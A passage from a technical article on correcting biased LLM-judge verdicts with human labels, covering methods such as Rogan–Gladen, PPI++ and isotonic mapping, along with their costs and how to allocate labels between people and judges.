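Lee and colleagues also worked out when their correction does better than a plain human estimate made from the same labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the net detection rate has to be above 0.71, and the true rate can't be too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met these conditions, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met them on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The company's judge would at best match the plain human estimate, and only if 43% of conversations were defective.

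The mix of positive and negative examples in the human labels also affects the precision of the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set to estimate the judge's two error rates, then using those estimates to choose how many examples of each kind to collect. In their simulations, this gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split. It wouldn't help the company, because the random sample it already has gives a standard error of 2.05 points. The proposed rule would give 2.07, and an equal split of 250 defective and 250 sound conversations would give 2.47.

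Chen and colleagues compared the corrections in simulations of 2,000 outputs, with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. Every correction produced intervals that contained the true rate close to the intended 90% of the time, though Rogan–Gladen's were often wider than necessary. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI's. With the weakest judge, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

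Their test on real votes compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and about 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. In some comparisons, the raw judge's interval contained the true win rate 0% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen interval always contained it, but was 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to narrow down the win rate much. PPI's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and PPI++'s were 27 to 30.

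Chen and colleagues leave out the most important comparison, which is between PPI++ and the human votes alone. By the usual formula, a 90% interval from those votes would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges had net detection rates between 0.14 and 0.46, and at this sample size they seem to have added nothing useful. The main benefit of PPI++ here was limiting the damage from a weak judge.

### When the true rate has moved

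PPI and PPI++ need labelled conversations that are a random sample of the traffic whose defect rate the company wants to measure. Suppose the company labels its 500 conversations in July and uses them to correct the judge's September rate. By then the true defect rate has doubled to 20%, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The judge flags 24% of conversations.

Rogan–Gladen gives (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20%, the correct rate. PPI still subtracts 7 points and gives 17%. PPI++ gives about 13% because it treats most of the rise in the judge's measured rate as sampling noise. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for their choice of correction. Their simulation varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75% while the true share elsewhere stayed at 50%, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

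This advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying stable, and a change in traffic can easily change them. If September's defects are of a new kind that the judge often misses, the Rogan–Gladen estimate will be wrong as well. The method is a reasonable way to get a provisional figure from old labels, but for a figure that matters, the company should label a random sample of September's conversations and use PPI++.

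### Very few labels

A few dozen labels give PPI++ little data for estimating its weight. If the company had labelled 50 conversations, it could expect the judge to flag 8 or 9, about 4 of them correctly. Two more correct flags would raise the weight from about 0.45 to 0.7, and two fewer would lower it to 0.2. Either weight would be acceptable for this judge, but the standard error formula treats the weight as known, so it tends to overstate the precision. A sample of 20 would contain no defects 12% of the time, and the weight, the estimate and the calculated standard error would then all be zero.

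PPI++ can still help at this scale when the outcome isn't rare. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used it to estimate the share of the top four results that were relevant in Amazon product search. Only 30 searches had human labels. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give. Sonnet's verdicts cost $946, which is a lot for the equivalent of 18 more labelled searches, but 3,000 verdicts gave nearly the same result as 60,000.

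Another option is to limit the values that the judge's estimated error rates can take. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the defect rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-flag rate together, by finding the values that make all the observed verdicts most likely. It restricts each error rate to a range that has a 75% probability of containing it, given the human labels. These ranges narrow as labels accumulate.

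For the support company, the allowed ranges would be about 72–85% for sensitivity and 9–12% for false flags. Without limits, the most likely values are 81% and 10.6%. Both are inside the ranges, so the limits don't change the estimate, which is 10.4%, the same as from PPI++. The limits only matter when the judge's rate on the unlabelled conversations pulls the error rates away from the values estimated from the human labels, which happens more often in small samples.

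On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot replies, Shen and colleagues reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A 9% reduction is roughly what one extra label for every ten would give. A version that first groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to 23% on the first dataset and about 30% on the second. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

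Restricting the error rates introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues show that fixing them at slightly wrong values leaves a bias that more data doesn't remove, so the unrestricted method eventually becomes more accurate. When defects are rare, a mistake in the false-flag rate does the most harm. Their proofs cover fixed values but not ranges that come from the same labels as the estimate, so the evidence for the practical version is experimental.

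### From a judge's grade to an expected human score

Many judges return a grade instead of a verdict, and a judge's 4 out of 5 may not correspond to any particular human score. Suppose people also score the quality of the company's 500 conversations from 0 to 100, and the judge grades them from 1 to 5.

| Judge's grade | Labelled conversations | Average human score | Score after mapping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
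| 1 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 42 |
| 3 | 150 | 41 | 42 |
| 4 | 150 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 100 | 85 | 85 |

*Monotone regression*, also called isotonic regression, turns grades into expected human scores on the assumption that a higher grade never means a lower expected score. It starts with the average human score for each grade. Wherever a grade has a lower average than the grade below it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their joint average, repeating this until the averages never fall as the grade rises. Here grade 3 has a lower average than grade 2, so both get (50 × 45 + 150 × 41)/200 = 42.

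The company then replaces each of the 20,000 conversations' grades with its mapped score and averages the scores. If 9% have grade 1, 10% grade 2, 29% grade 3, 31% grade 4 and 21% grade 5, the result is 57.7. On the labelled conversations, the mapped scores average 56.8, exactly the same as the human average.

PPI++ also works with grades, but it assumes that each extra grade is worth the same number of human points. In the table, moving from 3 to 4 is worth 28 points, while moving from 4 to 5 is worth only 15. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, PPI++ kept its intended coverage when the relationship was curved like this, but methods that fitted the curve gave narrower intervals.

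### Testing the mapping on five systems

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) builds an evaluation method around this kind of mapping. The method first fits a smooth curve to the judge's score and response length, because judges often favour long answers, then applies monotone regression to the result. To correct remaining bias, it adds the average difference between the trusted scores and predictions from mappings trained without those examples.

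They tested it on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system deliberately made unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, provided the trusted scores. The experiment therefore measures how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, not how well either matches human judgments. The full test covered 13 estimators, samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts, and trusted scores for 5% to 100% of each sample.

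| Method | Pairs of systems in the right order |
|---|---:|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% |
| Monotone mapping | 91.8% |
| Mapping that also uses response length | 94.4% |
| The same, combined with reweighted old responses | 94.1% |
| Reweighted old responses alone | 47.1% |

The 94% figure is an average over all sample sizes and shares of trusted scores. The best-known saving comes from one configuration, with about 5,000 prompts and trusted scores for 5% of one system's responses. There the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly for $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. This 14-fold saving depends on reusing one mapping for all five systems. For a single system the saving is about ninefold, and checking the mapping adds some cost.

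The ranking result is less impressive than it sounds, because raw scores already ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly and four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful system. Mapping improved the estimates themselves much more, reducing the typical error in a system's average score by 72%. The 95% intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The error and interval figures exclude the unhelpful system.

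With trusted scores for 5% of responses, uncertainty about the mapping made up about 90% of the total variance in one setting. Intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the true value only 15–52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan solved this problem with a bootstrap, which draws many random resamples of the data and refits the mapping on each.

They also tried to evaluate a new system from the old system's responses, by giving more weight to those the new system was likely to produce. As the table shows, this did no better than guessing. For every new system except the near-identical copy, only 19–49% of the old responses resembled what the new system would typically write, and the models' reported probabilities were unreliable. Generating fresh responses is usually cheap, so a team has little reason to use this method with open-ended text.

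In a separate experiment on 9,999 preference pairs, Landesberg and Narayan compared their mapping with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which has to reduce each score to a yes or no. The mapping's margin of error was ±1.5 points, against ±13.6 for Rogan–Gladen. But when they changed the share of wins in the labelled set from about 50% to 30% or 70%, the mapping was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. This result, from real data, supports Lee and colleagues' argument about shifting rates.

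### When the judge treats two systems differently

A correction learned on one system can fail on another because the judge may make different mistakes on each. In the earlier example, where the new version wrote longer replies, extra false flags raised the judge's rate to 21.5% while the true defect rate stayed at 10%. Correcting the 21.5% with the old version's error rates gives (0.215 − 0.10)/0.70 = 16.4%. The correction therefore increases the false difference between the versions from 4.5 points to 6.4.

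Landesberg and Narayan check for this by taking a small sample of trusted scores, usually 50 to 200, from each new system and testing whether the mapping's average error is zero. Their mapping passed on the three ordinary variants but failed on the unhelpful system, whose score it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That system was still correctly ranked last. In another test, on code, the mapping also failed when GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers.

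Passing such a test is weak evidence if the sample is small. With 100 labels, the support company could measure the judge's average error to within about 6 points. The extra false flags in the example raise that error by 4.5 points, so the test could easily miss them.

Fiedler shows how badly shared error rates can distort a comparison. He had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assess answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and the answer key provided the true labels. One version of the Rogan–Gladen correction applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models, as a team might do to collect fewer labels. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

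| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---:|---:|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind when it was really about 5 points ahead, and its confidence interval excluded zero. The judge's net detection rate was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler derives the size of the error this causes. For a model A corrected with model B's error rates, it is:

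bias = (A's true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − A's true rate) × difference in specificity) / B's net detection rate

PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, so a likely explanation is that the labelled third happened to favour Gemma.

The mathematics result is more worrying because the warning signs were mild. The judge's net detection rates for the two models were 0.40 and 0.52, and the confidence interval for their difference included zero. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still produced a clear lead for Qwen, although the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends that anyone comparing systems report the judge's net detection rate for each system and the difference between rates, with its confidence interval. He considers a small difference necessary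 but not sufficient for using the same error rates across systems.

### Comparing two versions

Using the same judge error rates for both versions makes a comparison look very precise. If the judge reads 20,000 conversations from each of the company's two versions and has the same error rates on both, the difference in defect rates is the difference in flag rates divided by 0.70, with a margin of error of only about 1.1 points. Using PPI++ with 500 separate human labels for each version gives a margin of about 3.1 points.

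The narrower margin is reliable only if the judge's error rates are almost identical on both versions. A false-flag rate just 1.6 points higher on the new version would hide a true fall in defects from 10% to 8%. The company couldn't rule this out even with 500 labels per version, because they measure the difference in false-flag rates only to within about 4 points. It therefore has little choice but to use separate labels and accept the wider margin, or to label more conversations if it needs to detect a two-point improvement.

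Testing both versions on the same customer requests can make the comparison more precise. Some requests are hard for any version, and comparing the two answers to each request removes part of the variation in difficulty. The analysis has to keep the pairs together, for example by resampling requests instead of individual answers in a bootstrap.

### Ranking many systems

Correcting every system with the same error rates can't change their order. The Rogan–Gladen formula subtracts one constant from the judge's rate for each system and divides by another, so the system with the lowest raw rate still has the lowest corrected rate. A correction can only improve a ranking if it uses something that differs between systems, such as separate human labels or response length. This probably explains why Landesberg and Narayan's ranking accuracy rose by less than a point with a plain mapping and by more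 when they included length.

Divekar describes a successful use of PPI++ at Amazon to rank three variants of a search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 LLM judgements. The labels took two hours of experts' time. The raw LLM scores were too high for all three variants and couldn't separate them. A live experiment confirmed the PPI++ ranking, and the top variant raised daily sales by 4.07%. This is encouraging, but three variants have only six possible orders, so one correct ranking could be luck.

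Comparing more systems makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. If the company tested five versions that all had a true defect rate of 10%, each with a standard error of 1.12 points, the lowest estimate would average about 8.7%. Five versions also make ten pairs, so a simple adjustment to keep the overall chance of a false difference at 5% widens the margin for each pair from 3.1 to 4.4 points. A fresh set of labels for the apparent winner would give a fairer estimate of its rate.

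Leaderboards add a further complication because they don't choose pairs of models at random. They often show voters closely matched or newly released models, and earlier votes influence which pairs come next. Standard PPI assumes that past results don't affect which outputs people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPI to this setting. Its method, PP-Rank, produces Bradley–Terry scores. The difference between two models' scores determines how likely people are to prefer one to the other, and a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

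PP-Rank weights each human vote by one over the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance, so frequently shown pairs don't dominate the scores. An LLM judge predicts votes for every pair on a large set of extra prompts, and the human votes correct its bias. The judge has a separate weight for each pair, which falls when its predictions for that pair are poor, as in PPI++.

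More precise rankings would be useful because, according to Sargent and colleagues, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. In experiments with real prompts, responses and judge scores, PP-Rank gave narrower intervals than human votes alone and confirmed more statements about which model ranked higher. In fully synthetic experiments, it reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%. A better judge lets a platform choose fewer pairs at random, but Sargent and colleagues prove that some random selection must always continue if the judge is imperfect.

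## Dividing a budget between humans, judges and small models

The corrections so far assume that the judge's verdicts are free. If each verdict costs money, the company might learn more by spending that money on human labels. Whether it would depends on *r*, the price of a verdict relative to a human label, and *c*, the correlation between verdicts and human labels. The square of *c* is the share of the variation in human labels that the verdicts explain. For the company's LLM judge, the covariance and variances from the PPI++ calculation give *c*² = 0.063²/(0.09 × 0.1411), or 0.31.

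### When a judge saves money

Suppose people label *n* conversations and the judge reads *M*, including those *n*. If a human label costs 1, the bill is *n* + *rM*. With the best PPI++ weight, the variance of the estimated defect rate is:

variance = σ² × [(1 − *c*²)/*n* + *c*²/*M*]

σ² is the variance of the human labels. The first term is the variation the judge's verdicts don't explain, and only more human labels reduce it. More verdicts reduce the second term.

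Doubling both *n* and *M* doubles the bill and halves the variance, so the product of the two depends only on how the company splits its money. Multiplying them out gives:

bill × variance = σ² × [(1 − *c*²) + *rc*² + *c*² × *n*/*M* + *r*(1 − *c*²) × *M*/*n*]

The last two terms have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens when *M*/*n* = *c*/√(*r*(1 − *c*²)), and the whole expression is then σ² × (√(1 − *c*²) + *c*√*r*)². With human labels alone it is σ². The judge therefore saves money only if:

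√(1 − *c*²) + *c*√*r* < 1

Squaring the left side gives the cost of the combination as a fraction of the cost of reaching the same precision with human labels alone.

| Variation explained (*c*²) | Saving if verdicts were free | Highest price at which a verdict pays, relative to a human label |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 7.2% |
| 0.31 | 31% | 9.3% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 17% |
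| 0.80 | 80% | 38% |

An LLM judge has to cost much less than a person to be worth using. Half the price is not low enough, even if the judge explains 80% of the variation in human labels.

### Two cases at LinkedIn's prices

If the company's LLM judge cost as much, relative to people, as the teacher in *SAGE*, *r* would be 92/154 and the left side would be 0.831 + 0.430 = 1.261. Squaring this gives 1.59, so the combination would cost about 59% more than human labels alone. Even that figure is slightly too low, because it assumes that the judge reads only 0.87 conversations for each one that people label, and PPI++ needs a verdict on every labelled conversation. Paying for those verdicts raises the extra cost to 60% and leaves no money for unlabelled conversations. Without unlabelled conversations, the verdicts don't improve the estimate, so the company should buy only human labels.

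Now suppose the company's distilled judge explains 25% of the variation and costs 1/154 as much as a person. The left side is 0.866 + 0.040 = 0.906, and its square is 0.82. The distilled judge therefore saves about 18%, because it is cheap enough to make up for explaining less than its teacher. At the best split, it reads about seven conversations for each human label.

This leaves out the cost of training the student. At the same prices, LinkedIn's 312,000 teacher labels cost as much as 186,000 human labels. A company that saves 18% on 500 human labels would never recover that cost. LinkedIn recovers it because its student handles much more work.

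*SAGE*'s human price is a floor, based on the lowest crowdwork rate, and dearer experts change the answer:

| Price of a human label | LLM judge, *c*² = 0.31 | Student, *c*² = 0.25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| *SAGE*'s figure | costs 59% more | saves 18% |
| 10 times as much | saves 7% | saves 23% |
| 100 times as much | saves 24% | saves 24% |
| So high that verdicts are practically free | saves 31% | saves 25% |

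The LLM judge starts to save money when a human label costs about 6.5 times *SAGE*'s figure, and it saves more than the student at about 120 times. Some teams are well past that point, such as Chang and colleagues, who paid $18 per item for human labels and a fifth of a cent for GPT-5, a ratio of about 8,400. At those prices the company's LLM judge would save 30%. A student would not be worth using to estimate the rate, because its weaker correlation would add more to the cost of human labels than its cheaper verdicts saved. The best split would be about 61 verdicts per human label, or roughly 31,000 verdicts for $66 alongside 500 labels for $9,000. The judge has already given verdicts on 20,000 conversations, which is close enough to that number.

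The calculations above treat *c* as known. With only 50 defects in the labelled sample, the company's *c*² of 0.31 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, so it isn't worth debating whether to use a judge whose price is near break-even.

### Why a judge rarely beats twice the data

Free verdicts save at most a fraction *c*² of the human labels, so large savings need a very high correlation. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that *c*² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system gets its task right. In this common situation, even unlimited free verdicts can't improve the estimate more than doubling the number of human labels would.

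The first of the proof's two steps uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased estimate is more precise than PPI++ here. An unbiased method that uses random human labels and yes-or-no verdicts can therefore multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − *c*²).

The second step finds the highest possible *c*². Once the system's accuracy and the judge's agreement with the truth are fixed, *c*² depends only on how the judge's errors divide between misses and false flags. It is highest when all the errors are false flags. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge agrees with the truth on 900. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. Then *c*² is 0.44, and using the judge is equivalent to having 1.8 times as many human labels. As the system's accuracy and the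 judge's agreement both approach 100%, this best-case *c*² approaches 0.5 and the multiple approaches 2.

The support company narrowly meets the condition, since its assistant handles 90% of conversations properly and its judge agrees with people on 89%. The actual multiple is 1.45, well below the limit. The cautious judge from the earlier comparison agrees with people on 93%, so the theorem's basic form doesn't cover it. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit of 2/ε for a judge that makes at least ε times as many errors as the system. The cautious judge makes about two-thirds as many, which gives a limit of 3, but its actual multiple is only 1.47. Although it misses more than half of the defects, it is about as useful as the company's own judge for estimating the rate.

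Under the 2/ε limit, a judge could cut the number of human labels needed tenfold only if it made at most a fifth as many errors as the system it evaluates. For an assistant with a defect rate of 10%, the judge would have to agree with people on at least 98% of conversations.

A weak judge of strong models can help much less than the limit allows. Suppose the task has two possible answers, and the evaluated model correctly answers every question the judge does and some others. Adding the judge then helps at most as much as having 1.125 times as many human labels. The judge's raw scores would also rank a group of such models in reverse order, because it marks each extra correct answer as wrong.

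The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using a judge less than doubled the effective number of labels, except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker. With GPT-4 judging chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the effective number sometimes came close to doubling but never did. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of a single answer helped a little. With this change, Llama 3.1 405B slightly more than doubled the effective number when it judged a model about five points less accurate than itself. Earlier applications of PPI that Dorner and colleagues reviewed had rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

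A judge isn't exempt from the theorem just because it is newer, since the condition compares a judge with the system it evaluates, and those systems have improved too. But the condition fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge with the refund policy and a log of the assistant's actions may make far fewer errors than the assistant. The theorem also assumes that every conversation is equally likely to get a human label, so better sampling might improve on its limit. For judges that return probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit of 2 only for PPI++, so another method might do better.

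### Judges that need more labels than they save

A judge can also increase the number of human labels a team needs. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, looked for cases where measuring a judge's error rates takes fewer labels than having people check a random sample. Eight models judged each other's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which adds images. This gave 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. Answer keys served as the human labels.

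Only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The calculation's assumptions favored the judges: unlimited free verdicts and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers to label, with no cost for finding those answers.

The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, which needed about 69% as many labels as a direct audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 needed four times as many labels as a direct audit, even though Claude judged 84% of the answers correctly. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of these questions correctly, so a judge can reach similar accuracy by accepting nearly every answer.

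Choi and colleagues then included the price of the judge's verdicts, using API prices from October 2026. For the six successful pairs, the break-even prices of a human label were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55, above which the judge saved money. At $18 per label, the judge would save money for five of the six pairs.

These results are about one particular correction. Choi and colleagues used Rogan–Gladen, which works from sensitivity and specificity, and didn't test PPI++. For Rogan–Gladen, the number of labels needed, relative to a direct audit, is:

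[*p*√(sens × (1 − sens)) + (1 − *p*)√(spec × (1 − spec))]² / [net detection rate² × *p*(1 − *p*)]

For the support company, this is 0.31²/(0.49 × 0.09), or 2.2, while PPI++ lets it use 31% fewer labels than a direct audit.

The same seems to hold for their own data. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones, and its verdicts were correct 70% of the time. Those figures imply that about 41% of the answers it judged were right. At that rate, Rogan–Gladen would need about four times as many labels as a direct audit, but PPI++ would need about 20% fewer. PPI++ with a well-chosen weight can't need more labels than a direct audit, because a weight of zero reduces it to a direct audit. The count of 6 in 56 is therefore much stronger evidence about Rogan–Gladen than about whether judges are useful.

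### Sorting by the system's own confidence

Choi and colleagues also tested a way to use fewer labels without a judge. Each model gave a probability from 1 to 100 that its answer was right. The researchers grouped the answers by this confidence, had "people" check a random sample from each group, and weighted each group's accuracy by its share of all answers.

For this to work, the confidence figures only have to separate answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't, because the human labels supply each group's actual accuracy. The figures themselves can be inaccurate. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident, one of them by almost 60 points.

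How the labels were divided between groups made a big difference to the error. The table gives the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy on MMLU-Pro with 200 labels. Choi and colleagues simulated the first three designs 5,000 times each, and the last row comes from the usual formula for a random sample.

| How 200 labels were divided | Typical error (points) |
|---|---:|
| Equally between groups | 4.56 |
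| In proportion to group size | 2.46 |
| Best possible division, using the true accuracies | 2.41 |
| No groups, plain random sample | 2.76 |

Dividing the labels equally among confidence groups did much worse than not grouping at all, because most answers had similar confidence and many of the labels went to a few sparse groups. Choi and colleagues compare the proportional design mainly with equal division. Its gain over a plain random sample is more modest, with 200 labels being about as informative as 250 chosen at random. The proportional design adds almost no cost, though, since the model reports its confidence along with its answer. A judge with free verdicts would have to explain about 20% of the variation to help as much.

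### A student corrected by its teacher

A team can use a student and a teacher together. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI++ to any number of judges with different prices. One arrangement the method can select is a cascade, in which the teacher corrects the student and people correct the teacher.

Suppose the student flags 20.5% of a very large number of conversations. The teacher's rate is 2.5 percentage points lower than the student's on a smaller sample that both judges scored. The human rate is 7 points lower than the teacher's on the 500 conversations with human labels. The estimate is 20.5 − 2.5 − 7 = 11.0%. The full method also gives each judge a weight, as PPI++ does.

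Each layer of the cascade has to pay for the variation that it adds to what the cheaper layers explain. Suppose again that the student explains 25% of the variation and the teacher 31%, and that the student's verdicts contain no useful information beyond the teacher's. The cost relative to human labels alone is then:

(√0.69 + √(0.06 × teacher's price) + √(0.25 × student's price))²

Both prices are relative to the price of a human label. If a human label costs 100 times *SAGE*'s figure, the cascade saves 27%, compared with 24% for either judge alone, and the best split is about 4 teacher verdicts and 75 student verdicts for each human label. If a human label costs 10 times *SAGE*'s figure, the cascade saves 18% and the student alone saves 23%, so the company would do better to leave the teacher out. The cascade becomes the best option when a human label costs about 29 times *SAGE*'s figure.

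### Finding the best allocation

With several judges, there are too many possible arrangements to compare by hand. Cowen-Breen and colleagues let a solver search them:

1. Every judge scores the conversations that people have already labelled. The team uses these to estimate how each judge's scores vary and how they correlate with the human labels and with each other.
2. The team lists the combinations of judges that it could run on the same conversation, with a price for each combination.
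3. The solver chooses how many conversations each combination should read and what weight each score gets. It minimises the variance within the budget, on condition that each judge's weights add up to zero across the combinations, so that its bias cancels.
4. The team runs the judges and combines the scores.

For any given weights, the best number of conversations for a combination is proportional to the standard deviation of its weighted score divided by the square root of its price, the same square-root rule as in the two-source condition. Substituting this rule leaves only the weights to solve for, and the resulting problem is a second-order cone programme, which standard software solves quickly. Separate budgets, such as one for people and one for computing, lead to a slightly harder type of problem that the same software can handle.

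The number of combinations doubles with each added judge. A version that considers only each judge alone and all judges together did about as well in the experiments, though nobody has proved that it always will.

If the correlations are known exactly, no other method with the same budget has a smaller worst-case error. In practice, the team has to estimate them from limited human labels. Cowen-Breen and colleagues got the best results with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls noisy correlation estimates towards a simpler pattern.

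### Three tests of the method

Each of the three experiments started with 250 labelled items and varied the budget for judges. The first estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude 2.1 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost about four times as much as Flash. Pro's verdicts correlated no better with the human votes than Flash's, so using Pro alone was never the best choice. With a small budget, the solver allocated nearly all of it to Flash. As the budget grew, it increasingly used both judges, because together they explained more of the variation in the human votes than either did alone.

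The second experiment estimated the share of correct solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The judges were all one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, forced to answer after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Anyone who pays for the 500-word version also gets the shorter ones for little extra, so using several versions costs less than the sum of their separate prices. Verdicts reached after longer reasoning correlated better with the truth but weren't generally less biased. With a small budget, the solver relied on the 125-word version. With a larger one, it produced a cascade by itself, using shorter versions to correct longer ones.

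In the third experiment, small groups of a cheap model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, debated whether biographies of 524 computer scientists were consistent with known facts. Adding debaters improved accuracy more than adding a second round of debate. The "true" labels were majority votes of five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cowen-Breen and colleagues justify this with an earlier study of a different model, ChatGPT, which agreed with people on over 95% of 100 samples. The experiment therefore tests whether cheap judges can estimate an expensive judge's labels.

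The method had a lower error than plain sampling and every version of PPI++ at all the budgets tested, in all three experiments. Its confidence intervals were slightly less reliable in the third experiment, where coverage fell about a percentage point short of 95% on large budgets. The method learns its weights from the same labels it uses for the estimate, which introduces a small bias, and this bias remains as more judge verdicts narrow the interval. The shortfall disappeared with 1,000 labels. With only 10 labels, the method still had the lowest error, but its intervals missed the true value far too often, as did those of every other method.

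The experiments used existing human labels, so they tested only how to divide money between judges. A team still deciding how many labels to buy can include their price in the same calculation, but it first needs some labels to estimate the correlations.

### Choosing what people label

All these allocations fix the number of labels in advance and draw conversations at random. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allocates the budget conversation by conversation instead. The method uses easily computed features, such as text length, to predict the likely size of the error for each combination of judges. It then picks a combination and sets the probability of buying a human label in proportion to the expected error. The budget covers the judges' verdicts and the human labels, except for the initial labels used to train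 the error predictor.

To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides each measured error by the probability of labelling that conversation, much as PP-Rank does with votes.

Brawand and colleagues tested this on artificial data, income records, bank marketing data and hospital summaries written by a language model. In the hospital test, two Nemotron models checked summaries against laboratory results. The researchers had altered some results, so the labels recorded whether they had made a change and didn't involve clinicians' judgement. The method could produce narrower confidence intervals than methods with a single judge, but the gain varied with the prices, the budget and the pattern of errors.

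Adaptive spending can also apply to the judges alone. In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study which judge should score each answer, and how many times, to get an accurate score for every answer. They show that each answer should go to the single judge with the lowest price multiplied by variance. Their algorithm spends part of the budget estimating those variances, and it beat an even split on a dataset of rated answers. But the method uses no human labels and assumes that every judge is right on average, so it can't correct a biased one.

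### Adaptive or fixed sampling

Researchers disagree about whether choosing uncertain items for labelling is worthwhile. Brawand and colleagues think a fixed sampling rate wastes labels on easy cases. Cowen-Breen and colleagues prefer to fix the allocation in advance, because labelling then never exceeds the budget and the confidence intervals are easier to justify. Adaptive rules like those Brawand and colleagues use meet the budget only on average.

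The possible gain depends on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread. Let *u* be the typical size of the error expected on an item. If labels are scarce and the predictions of *u* are accurate, the best adaptive rule needs this fraction of the labels that a fixed rate would:

(average of *u*)² / average of *u*²

Brawand and colleagues' artificial dataset suits adaptive sampling very well. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for about 70% of the items and 2 for the rest. Going by the noise alone, adaptive sampling would need only 0.37 times as many labels as uniform sampling for the same precision, a saving of 63%. In Choi and colleagues' audit of GPT-5.5, by contrast, the best possible division of labels between confidence groups saved only about 4% compared with a proportional division.

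The support company falls between these. Flagged conversations are defective 47% of the time and passed ones 2.4%, so *u* is 0.50 for flagged conversations and 0.15 for passed ones. The fraction is 0.73. If the company labels flagged conversations at about three times the rate of passed ones, 500 labels give a standard error of about 0.95 points, compared with 1.12 for PPI++ and 1.34 for a plain random sample. Without the judge, people would need to label nearly 1,000 random conversations to reach about the same standard error.

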